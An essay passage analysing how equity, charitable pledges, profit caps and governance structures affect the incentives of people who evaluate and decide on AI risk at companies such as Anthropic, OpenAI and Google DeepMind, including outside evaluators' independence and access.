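If the company's leaders act on any warning that puts the risk above 30%, the evaluator paid in cash gets 90% of the dangerous models stopped and the shareholder gets 50%. But if the leaders act only on warnings that put the risk above 50%, they ignore the evaluator paid in cash every time, while the shareholder still gets half of the dangerous models stopped. Greenblatt thought a key question was how much of the problem comes from evaluators failing to raise the alarm and how much from everyone else failing to heed it.

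Scholl disagreed, arguing that an evaluator should estimate the risk objectively and the company should then do what it had already decided to do at that level of risk. If the company's response depends on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much her warning cost her, Scholl argued, its way of managing risk is broken. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect AI companies to have an ideal process, and he thought actions fixed in advance were hard to get right. He still concluded that the companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

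The example also makes the shareholder look more useful than she is, because it lets evaluators answer only yes or no. An evaluator paid in cash could report a probability and save her strongest warnings for the cases in which a shareholder would have spoken up. If her colleagues trusted her, they would learn everything a shareholder could have told them and more.

Jacob Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, and that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Giving up the shares was an unusually costly signal that he was serious, and it also removed his own conflict of interest. But his resignation post was hugely popular before he mentioned the equity, so the sacrifice can't account for the attention it got. Someone who sends this signal by resigning also can't go on evaluating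 the company's models from the inside.

### A small bill, if few people count

One reply to Scholl's post objected that companies couldn't afford to pay in cash. It estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity, roughly $600,000 each, for 1,000 employees would take another $600 million in cash every year. But Scholl was proposing this only for risk evaluators, and 50 of them would need $30 million. OpenAI was reportedly losing $5 billion a year at the time, so this would have increased its losses by 0.6%. Even that overstates the cost, because the company would keep the shares it would otherwise have given them.

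New pay offers don't seem to have grown much since then. In late 2025, a commenter on another LessWrong post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level staff at about $550,000. But the shares can now rise faster after the offer. Shares worth $600,000 at the price of the spring 2026 funding round were worth about $846,000 at the listing price. An evaluator who had taken cash would have missed a gain of $246,000 in a few months, and a company might have to offer her more to compensate. If it doubled the cash, 50 evaluators would cost $60 million a year, which is still small for a company whose offering raised $81 billion.

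The shares evaluators already hold are now a bigger problem than their new pay. If an evaluator with $10 million in shares receives her next $600,000 in cash instead of stock, she ends the year with 94% of the shares she would otherwise have had. To remove her conflict of interest, she would have to sell the old shares as well. At the mean holding of $44 million, buying out 50 evaluators would cost $2.2 billion, or about a third of what OpenAI spent on its August buyback. A switch to cash would work much better for new hires, who have no shares yet but also know less about the company's models.

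All of these figures depend on who counts as an evaluator. Commenters on the post suggested company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. One commenter would have preferred that no technical or policy employee hold equity, but suspected this would be too expensive. A company that replaces equity with cash only for evaluators has to specify who carries out the evaluations and who makes the final decision, which it ought to do anyway. This policy would also make people on other teams more reluctant to move into evaluation, since they would give up any further growth in their equity.

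A short list leaves out the people who matter most, the executives who decide whether a risk is acceptable. Evaluators only estimate the risk. If an evaluator paid in cash correctly reports a 12% chance of catastrophe, but a founder's shares have raised his threshold for acceptable risk from 10% to 16.7%, the company will still proceed. Scholl's proposal protects the estimate but not the threshold. It is still easy enough to be worth doing, and one reader of Scholl's post pointed out that outsiders could learn something from seeing which companies made such an easy change.

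### How to stop caring about Google's share price

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, faced this question when Google DeepMind offered him a job with Google stock that would vest over about four years. He wanted to think clearly about research and deployment without noticing that he "might get more money for making societally risky plays". He first thought of declining the equity, but it was a larger part of the pay than he had realised. He and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, discussed the alternatives in a dialogue they posted there.

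They wanted to hedge the stock, which means adding a second investment whose value moves in the opposite direction. For example, a grant of 4,000 shares at $200 each would be worth $800,000.

The simplest hedge is a short sale. The researcher borrows 4,000 shares, sells them at once for $800,000, and later returns the shares that he receives from Google. Whatever happens to the price, he is left with $800,000. But if the price rises, his broker can demand cash that he doesn't have yet. If he changes jobs after a year, when he has received only 1,000 shares and the price has reached $300, he must pay $900,000 for 3,000 shares that he sold for $600,000. Until he buys them, he profits if Google does badly, which is a conflict of interest in the other direction.

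Turner preferred a collar, which uses options. The researcher buys the right to sell his shares at $200 and pays for it by selling someone else the right to buy them at $200. Either way, the shares sell for $200. The researcher would still face demands for cash, and he wouldn't know how long he would be employed or whether he would get extra grants for good work. Turner considered adding new collars over time, but their prices would follow the market and wouldn't lock in today's price.

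Habryka thought a private forward contract would fit better. At each vesting date, a buyer would pay a price agreed at the start for the shares that had just vested, and the contract would end if Turner left Google. Habryka guessed that finding a buyer would be hard if Turner gave up less than 2% of the shares' value ($16,000 on this grant), and that he would quite likely find one at 10% ($80,000). Turner was willing to pay 2%. A buyer would have good reason to ask for more. If Google's share price doubled, Turner would have to keep selling at the old price, and he could end the contract by taking a job elsewhere just when it had become valuable to the buyer.

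They also discussed a simple promise to give to charity any gain above the shares' value on the day he joined. The table compares the results for a researcher who stays for all four years and sells everything at the final price.

| | Price falls to $100 | Price stays at $200 | Price rises to $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge | $400,000 | $800,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Short sale, collar or forward contract, before costs | $800,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |
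| Donating the gains | $400,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 |

Someone who donates the gains on their Google shares no longer profits from making the company more valuable, but still bears the full loss if it becomes less valuable. That remaining incentive is the more harmful one for a person who might have to call for a halt, since a halt could reduce the company's value.

When Turner received his contract, it mentioned a policy that prohibited employees from hedging Google stock, and he concluded that this "probably kills most workarounds". One reader thought the rule might cover only hedges based on inside information. Another replied that public companies commonly forbid staff to trade options on their employer's stock or sell it short, and that even a private note promising to sell shares to a friend at a set price would count as a derivative. These rules keep employees from using what they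 learn at work to bet against their employer, but they also prevent a safety researcher from hedging away his exposure to the share price.

A company could give its researchers the same protection without any hedging. Turner considered asking Google to promise him a fixed dollar amount of stock at each vesting date instead of a fixed number of shares. He could then sell the shares as soon as they vested, as several readers advised him to do anyway. One of them had estimated that an investor with fairly normal risk aversion should be willing to pay about 4% a year to avoid holding a single giant company's stock. By that estimate, many employees should prefer cash to shares of the same value, even apart from any conflict of interest.

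### Who holds the stop button?

Some readers thought Turner's worry was unfounded because one person's work barely moves Google's share price, which depends far more on its advertising business and the wider economy. The numbers support this for everyday work. If a researcher's decision lowered the price by 0.01%, the owner of 4,000 shares would lose $80. A Google executive who works on safety said that the share price basically never entered into normal decisions. Public statements were the exception, because a bad one could hurt the stock and even a brilliant talk wouldn't help it. An executive with no shares might be just as careful, out of duty or to avoid embarrassment.

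Habryka answered that one should plan for success. Most researchers will never make a decision that affects the share price, but one of them might end up in charge of the "stop button" for Google's AI research, or testify to Congress that the company should shut that research down. If pressing the button lowered the price by 10%, the same researcher would lose $80,000. Turner replied that he could pay for a costlier hedge if he ever became that important. Habryka said he would be more comfortable giving the button to someone who had already committed to one. Both thought it would be better for people outside Google to control the button, though Habryka didn't expect that to happen. One reader suspected that Google would rather give it to someone with money in the company.

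An Anthropic evaluator with the median holding would lose $1 million from the same 10% fall, and a halt could easily cause a larger fall.

Other readers said that the wish to get on with colleagues and share the team's mission would influence Turner more than his stock would. That is plausible, and the experiment in which agents on a flat fee still leaned towards their clients supports it, but it isn't a good reason to keep the shares. Habryka accepted that the social pressure was probably larger, but said it was also much harder to remove. He thought that a researcher who could get rid of the financial distortion in 20 hours should do so.

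### Should safety staff earn less?

In the autumn of 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic decide what character and values its Claude models should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He admitted that equity might make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to live so that he could afford to leave, or to see the shares lose their value.

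Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable taking the equity at all. Carlsmith answered that the conflict of interest was real, and that refusing the shares would go far towards removing it and would show others that he had no such bias. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could give much of it away, and it would also give him security, freedom in his later career and the means to help his family. He decided to accept the equity for the time being and keep the question open.

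Carlsmith was less sure what companies should do. If they paid safety staff in cash and kept their total pay the same, nobody would have a financial reason to avoid safety work. If companies withheld the equity, or if other people pressured safety staff to refuse it, those employees would earn far less than colleagues who make the models more capable. A safety researcher offered $550,000, two thirds of it in equity, would be left with about $183,000. Carlsmith worried that the lower pay would deter people who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money, and he thought many strong AI researchers might be like that.

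Safety evaluators have to be good enough to find what a model's developers missed, and a company that pays them a third of what the developers earn will lose some of the best candidates. One could argue that low pay screens out the people whose judgment money is most likely to distort, leaving the work to those who care least about money. But evaluators on low pay may look for other rewards, such as a better job on another team, and these can also distort their judgment. Paying evaluators as much as developers, but in cash, avoids most of the dilemma, so a rich company has little reason to ask its safety staff for a financial sacrifice.

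An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion said that equity contributed only a "tiny tiny fraction" of his biases, compared with his friends, his status and his secure job. He couldn't recall thinking about his shares when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee conceded that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. Even if he is right about himself, that is a good argument for paying safety evaluators in cash, since a company can prove how it pays them but not whether owning shares would affect their judgment.

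A commenter in the same discussion refined the argument about costly signals, suggesting that an evaluator may persuade colleagues within her company by reminding them that she will lose money too. But the public can't easily tell what is good for the company, and many people already think AI firms talk about extinction to promote their products, so it is better for her to hold no shares if she wants to convince the public.

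### Evaluators from outside

A company can also bring in people it has never employed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an outside evaluator needs, and specifies that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Anthropic is essentially applying Scholl's principle to outsiders, while it pays its own staff partly in equity.

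In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR researchers access like that of its employees, on terms described in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

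METR has stricter rules about money than most charities. It relies on donations and turns down any from employees of the leading AI companies. It has never accepted funding from an AI company, and according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments. The companies do give it access to their models and large amounts of free use.

OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures and "cool off periods". In other fields, that term means a wait before an inspector may work for the company she inspected.

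Transluce, another nonprofit, accepts donations from AI company employees but reports how much it gets. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* shows that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Its budget therefore depends partly on the fortunes of AI companies, whether or not its staff own shares. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and a suspicious reader could imagine a bias in either direction, because OpenAI's employees help fund it but employees of OpenAI's main rival gave about five times as much. Transluce gives funders no editorial control and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. According to Transluce's *Governance*, it follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, that requires evaluators to publish their conflict-of-interest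 rules.

A ban on holding shares can miss other financial interests. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inner workings of AI models, for more than $5 billion. According to the report, relayed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives. Whatever they were, a company's owners can have a large financial interest in OpenAI's goodwill without owning any of OpenAI, if OpenAI might buy the company or become its customer.

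A complete ban is also hard to apply now that several AI companies trade on stock exchanges. Carlsmith already held shares in public companies whose value depends on AI. Scholl would ideally have people who influence risk assessments sell such shares too, but he recognised that this is hard when AI makes up so much of the market. But small indirect holdings matter little. If an evaluator has $500,000 in a pension fund that has put 2% of its money into Anthropic, a 30% fall in Anthropic's shares costs her $3,000.

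### Dependence without shares

Outside evaluators need access to a model, and the company they are judging decides how much they get. METR could test models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company's involvement because anyone can download them, but it lists its evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post before publication.

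Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

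In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that accounting rules would treat an auditor as having a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) adds that many evaluation groups have grown with effective altruism funding and that people move between these groups and the industry. One of his examples is the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and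 ethics.

These ties could make an evaluator more lenient, but people who worry about AI are also unusually willing to say that a model is dangerous. It would be hard to find experts on the most advanced models who have no connection to the few companies that make them. It is also much easier to write and check rules about money than rules about friendship.

OpenAI's assessors have less access than METR has at Anthropic. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI and may explain publicly what limited their work. OpenAI can't ask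 Apollo to redact a finding merely because it is unflattering. But Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment for its six weeks at OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI also approves each team member and may screen them for conflicts of interest, so it helps decide who is independent enough to assess it. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what it got. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will probably be writing its findings on OpenAI while still negotiating with the company for future access.

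## Does a promise to give the money away remove the incentive?

Many people at Anthropic have kept their equity and promised to give much of it to charity. If such promises removed the conflict of interest, nobody would have to refuse shares or take a pay cut to avoid it. Whether they do depends on what people have promised and why they want the money.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their personal equity to charity. Employees can pledge shares too, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by relatively early employees, on up to half of their equity, and one for each pledged by later hires, on up to a quarter. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half the staff take part. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a subsidiary, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which can make large donations to nonprofits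 or pay particular groups of people directly, according to *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026).

At the offer price of $83, set on 18 November 2026, the commitments were worth roughly this much:

| Commitment | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | $112 billion |
| Staff pledges | about 240 million | $20 billion |
| Company match on staff pledges | over 550 million | $46 billion |
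| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $70 billion |

The two staff figures are the least certain. They rest on a TechCrunch estimate, cited in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026), that employees had pledged about $23 billion and would draw $53 billion in matches at about $95 a share. About three billion shares in total are meant for good causes, so each $1 drop in the share price would cost those causes about $3 billion.

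OpenAI's staff seem to have had fewer chances to give, though the company has run donation rounds for current employees. Most of the charitable money tied to OpenAI belongs to its foundation, which owns 26% of the company. Olson values that stake at about $130 billion, though at the $852 billion valuation it would be worth about $220 billion.

### What a founder keeps

A founder who gives away 80% of her $19.9 billion in shares keeps about $4 billion. She would have much less to spend on herself, but she would still be one of the richest people in the world.

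The pledge also reduces her selfish incentive by less than one might expect. A 30% fall in the share price would cost her $1.2 billion of her own money instead of $6 billion, but that is still 30% of her personal fortune, and the percentage can matter more than the amount. With the logarithmic utility used earlier, a founder with $20 billion would accept a 4.4% risk of death to double her money, and one with $4 billion would accept 4.8%. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk rises from about one in 140,000 to one in 28,000. The pledge therefore makes a purely selfish founder very slightly more willing to gamble, because she has less money and so more use for another billion.

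A promise to keep only a fixed sum would do more to remove the incentive. If a founder with a stake worth at least $10 billion kept $1 billion and gave away the rest, neither a 30% nor a 90% fall in the share price would reduce the amount she kept. She would have a selfish reason to protect the company only if it were close to collapse.

The pledge also does nothing about the desire for control. A founder keeps her say over the special voting share as long as she holds at least 2% of the ordinary voting shares she had at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

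### A donor still wants the shares to rise

Someone who plans to give her shares to a malaria charity has a reason to want them to be worth more, and the company's match makes that reason stronger. Take an early employee with $10 million of equity who pledges half of it:

| | Her own money | Charity's money | Her loss if the price falls 30% | Charity's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $10 million | none | $3 million | none |
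| Half pledged, no match | $5 million | $5 million | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Half pledged, 3-to-1 match | $5 million | $20 million | $1.5 million | $6 million |

If she cares only about herself, the pledge halves her stake. But each dollar she gives up sends four to charity, so if she values a dollar for her charity at more than 25 cents of her own money, the matched pledge increases her stake in the share price. Tax aside, the pledge is worth making to her under the same condition. An employee who gives willingly because she cares about the cause should therefore care at least as much about a rising share price as she did before the pledge. Without a match, the same is true if she values a dollar for charity as highly as one of her own.

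Not everyone gives money away because they care about what it will fund. A founder might pledge her shares to protect her reputation, or because she doesn't want to profit from something she considers so dangerous. Her pledge does weaken her financial incentive, because she gives up the money and cares less than other donors about what it will fund.

The Anthropic employee who called equity a "tiny tiny fraction" of his biases has made a legally binding pledge to donate half of his shares. He accepted that money pledged to charity could still bias him, but said his own shares added little to that bias because many colleagues planned to support similar causes with far more money. He thought he would have had 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed if he had refused all equity. This is a problem for the proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash, because an evaluator who owns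 no shares may still care a great deal about what happens to the $66 billion that her colleagues and the company have set aside.

The Public Benefit Fund could add to this pressure. Anthropic's board may give it another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first addition at about $124.50 a share. Just below that price, the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion. The addition would give it about 340 million more shares, worth $42 billion, for a total of nearly $148 billion. A director who wanted the fund to do as much good as possible would therefore have a reason to push the share price past that threshold, even if she owned no shares herself. However, the board doesn't have to make the addition, which would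 shrink other shareholders' stakes by about 2%.

### What a good cause loses in a catastrophe

A sincere donor also has a strong reason for caution, because an AI catastrophe would kill the people she wants to help. Suppose charities can save one life for every $5,000. The founders' $112 billion would save about 22 million people, and doubling it would save another 22 million. If a gamble could either double the money or kill all eight billion people, a donor who wanted to save as many lives as possible would accept a risk of at most 0.28%, far below the 4.8% that a selfish founder with logarithmic utility would accept. The limit would be lower still if the charities ran out of cheap ways to save lives, or if the donor counted future generations.

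Giving the money away can improve a founder's incentives even if she still wants the shares to rise. A selfish founder weighs her own pleasure against the risk of her own death, whereas an altruistic one weighs the good and harm she might do to others, and an AI catastrophe could do far more harm than any charity could do good.

A rival may build the system anyway. The malaria charity gets Anthropic's money only if Anthropic succeeds, while the catastrophe could come from either company. If an equally dangerous rival has a 90% chance of proceeding, Anthropic's restraint would prevent only a tenth of the expected deaths, and the donor's limit rises from 0.28% to about 2.7%. Money meant for charity strengthens the incentive to race in the same way as money meant for personal spending.

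The donor may also want to spend the money on AI safety. Someone who believes that another $112 billion would cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points should accept nearly two points of extra risk to get it. This may be the easiest of these arguments to abuse, because nobody knows how much risk such a sum would remove. A founder who wants to proceed can choose an optimistic figure and feel that she is proceeding for the sake of safety. She would probably reject the same argument from a tobacco executive who offered to fund cancer research by selling more cigarettes.

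### A promise is not yet a gift

Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to Canelakes. The pledges aren't legally binding, and the founders haven't settled when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. A founder can change her mind and keep her shares at any point before she hands them over.

History gives some reason to doubt that the founders will keep their promise. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects donors who made their money from AI to feel more urgency, because they see both great promise and great peril in it. The founders' delay so far is weak evidence that they won't give the money away, since the lockup on their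 shares can last up to a year after the listing.

An irrevocable gift removes the donor's selfish motive, but only for the shares given away. Many employees use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that takes ownership of the gift at once and lets the donor recommend later where the money should go. These funds have no annual payout requirement, so working charities may wait years for the money. The conflict of interest, however, depends more on when the fund sells the shares. Suppose an employee puts $5 million of Anthropic shares into a fund. If the fund keeps them, she can no longer spend the money on herself, but the amount she can direct to her favourite causes still depends on Anthropic's share price. If the fund sells them at once and buys a broad mix of investments, the share price hardly matters to her any more, even if the fund gives nothing to charities for ten years.

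Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2025 they went further than a pledge and transferred their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. The transfer removed their financial interest in the shares, but if the nonprofit still holds them, the couple have a charitable interest in their value.

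Donors who expect the shares to rise also have a reason to delay selling or even to buy more. The employee with the binding pledge believed that many of his colleagues had used the proceeds of earlier share sales to exercise more options, so that they could give away much more later if the price rose. If he was right, their wish to do good made them more dependent on Anthropic's success. Holding shares to give more later makes sense only if donors expect to have time to spend the money before any catastrophe, and a reader in the same discussion thought that time was running out.

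### Who will pay the critics?

Some of the money will go to groups that study the dangers of AI, including a few that assess or criticise Anthropic. If the staff gave a tenth of their $66 billion in pledges and matches to AI safety over ten years, that would be $660 million a year. Coefficient Giving has given away more than $8 billion since 2014, a similar yearly average, but across all its causes.

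Anthropic's employees could change what these groups say without asking them to. Donors tend to support work they think is sensible, and most people who choose to work at Anthropic think it is sensible to build advanced AI carefully. They may therefore give generously to groups that test models or look for ways to make them safer, and less to groups that want governments to halt development. Suppose testers and campaigners for a halt each have $50 million a year, and Anthropic's staff give another $80 million to the testers and $20 million to the campaigners. Both would have more money, but the campaigners' share of the total would fall from 50% to 35%. There would be more testing jobs for young researchers and more testers for journalists to quote.

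Dependence can also discourage a group from publishing an unwelcome finding. Transluce, which got 32% of its 2025 revenue from the holdings of Anthropic employees, would lose about 10% of its revenue if the shares fell by 30% and the same donors gave the same number of shares. It would lose much more if a harsh report offended those donors. Even honest staff may know this when they decide what to investigate next. Medical researchers funded by drug companies face a similar problem, although a drug company can coordinate its grants and thousands of separate donors can't.

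The company's match may further skew where employees give. It covers gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, which under American law may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. An early employee can therefore turn one dollar into four for a research institute, but not for a political campaign for stricter AI laws. Tax law similarly favours charities, so Anthropic may not have intended this effect. The employee who pledged half his equity came to think the pledge might have been a mistake, because political giving could be worth more than the match and the tax savings.

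Canelakes reports, however, that Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would be unlikely to do that, though Anthropic might still prefer rules that suit it.

The donors may well not act as a bloc. Employees who joined because they were afraid of AI, or who now want the company to stop training new models, might well pay for criticism that outsiders would never fund. Others care more about poverty or animals, and a donation to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, doesn't affect AI safety groups. The donors could shift the field without agreeing about everything, but only if they lean in the same direction, and nobody yet knows whether they will.

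Safety groups can also turn to other funders. Governments pay for some of the work, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, and large American foundations with no origins in the AI industry have begun to support it. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, once among the movement's biggest donors, is in prison for fraud. But a group with fifty donors who all work at Anthropic is less secure than it looks, because a fall in the company's share price would hurt all fifty. Coefficient Giving isn't fully independent of Anthropic either, because its founders have invested in the company.

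METR avoids the problem by refusing donations from employees of the leading AI companies. This protects its independence but may leave it smaller than evaluators that accept the money, just as the companies' models become harder to test. Evaluators with the strictest rules could then lose influence to those with the loosest. DeVaan, who has studied the donations of the ultra-rich, told Fortune (2026) that "the fox can't guard the henhouse", and that the public should decide what AI companies owe to society. Evaluators could be funded by taxes so that they don't depend on a company's share price, but governments also have an interest in the AI industry's success.

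The effect on the critics should be visible within a few years. The worry about dependence would look justified if Anthropic's employees provided nearly half of all donations to AI safety groups, and groups that had called for binding limits on AI companies grew much more slowly than the rest. It would look exaggerated if most of the money came from elsewhere and groups funded by Anthropic's staff kept publishing findings that cost the company money.

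## What could weaken the link between personal wealth and the decision to proceed?

Paying evaluators in cash protects the estimate of a model's risk, and a pledge changes what a founder does with her money, but people with very large shareholdings still decide whether to proceed. A company could influence that decision more directly by limiting what anyone can gain, giving power to people who own no shares, or taking back pay when things go wrong. The law could also make companies pay for more of the damage they cause. AI companies or banks have tried most of these measures, so there is some evidence of how well they work and how people get around them.

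### A ceiling on profits

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond it would belong to the nonprofit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, so a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect, as TechCrunch pointed out. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and Altman put the figure in "single digits" in 2021, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

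Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay data, reported that OpenAI employees' profit participation units could grow to at most ten times their value when granted. The limit was based on the grant's value because employees had invested no money. On those terms, a $500,000 grant could pay at most $5 million.

A cap changes a person's attitude to risk only when the value of their claim gets close to it. Suppose a risky launch is equally likely to double or halve the value of a claim capped at $1 billion. If the claim is worth $100 million, the holder gains $25 million on average, the same as without a cap. If it is worth $900 million, the holder can gain only $100 million but could lose $450 million, for an average loss of $175 million, compared with an average gain of $225 million without the cap. A cap of 100 times therefore has little effect while a company is small but a large effect once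 it is worth hundreds of billions, which is roughly when OpenAI removed it.

The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise OpenAI's profit cap by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a cap of 100 times the investment into 619 times after ten years. Then the October 2025 recapitalisation replaced the capped claims with conventional shares, whose holders all benefit in proportion when the company gains value (OpenAI's *Our structure*). OpenAI made the change partly for money. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't converted. OpenAI was still losing money when it converted, so the nonprofit never collected any profit above the caps.

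The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company instead. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. If the caps had totaled $1 trillion, an invented figure, the foundation would be better off with 26% as long as the company was worth less than about $1.35 trillion. If the company was worth $5 trillion, the foundation would have $1.3 trillion instead of $4 trillion. Private shareholders and staff now get most of the gain in the extraordinary case OpenAI designed the cap for.

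The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected to OpenAI's conversion. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), but the final version kept it. The officials preserved the nonprofit's control but allowed OpenAI to remove its profit caps. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, treats the caps and the nonprofit's control as parts of a single design for putting safety ahead of profit.

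A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of any extremely large future profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed the idea and included an illustrative scale that works like income tax. A company would give nothing from annual profits below 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything higher. If world output were $120 trillion, a company with profits of $200 billion would give $0.8 billion. One with profits of $3 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned, would give about $371 billion, or 12%.

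The clause would barely change a founder's reasons to proceed, because shareholders would keep the other 88%. In Tan's example of two racing developers, going first is better than following once the prize exceeds 1.25, and a 12% levy raises that threshold to only 1.42. The clause is better suited to sharing the gains than to slowing developers down. No leading AI company appears to have signed one, and a company that did could keep its reported profits low by spending more or by moving profitable work to an affiliate that hadn't signed.

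### Deciders who own nothing

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustee seats. When former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined in 2026, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity and are independent of its managers and investors. The trust's special share carries no right to money. A fixed fee for serving wouldn't rise with the share price either, but a trustee who wanted to keep receiving it might avoid displeasing the other trustees, because they re-elect one another every year.

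The trust's main power is to choose and remove four of the company's seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus rules out any role for trustees in daily management or setting strategy. The trust must receive advance notice of some actions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) assumes that this notice is meant to give the trust's directors time to stop such actions.

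These directors may be less disinterested than the trustees. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that companies often pay directors in shares to align their interests with stockholders' interests. Anthropic's first-day release from the lockup covered directors as well as staff, which suggests that some non-founder directors own equity.

The trust also lacked a board majority in late October 2026, because one of its four seats was empty and its directors held only three of the six filled seats. loops describes a charter from shortly before the listing under which the chief executive could break a tie. The trust's control over one of its four seats is also limited, according to iFeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the trust names a new director to that seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse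 and let Anthropic's employees decide by vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee.

The founders' special share normally elects the three remaining directors. If the employees sided with the founders on the fourth, the two groups would have chosen four of the seven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the two groups can overrule the trust. The employees vote through a class of share that carries no right to money, but most of them also hold equity worth millions. In a close contest, an arrangement meant to remove financial interest from the decision would therefore leave the decision to people with a great deal of money at stake.

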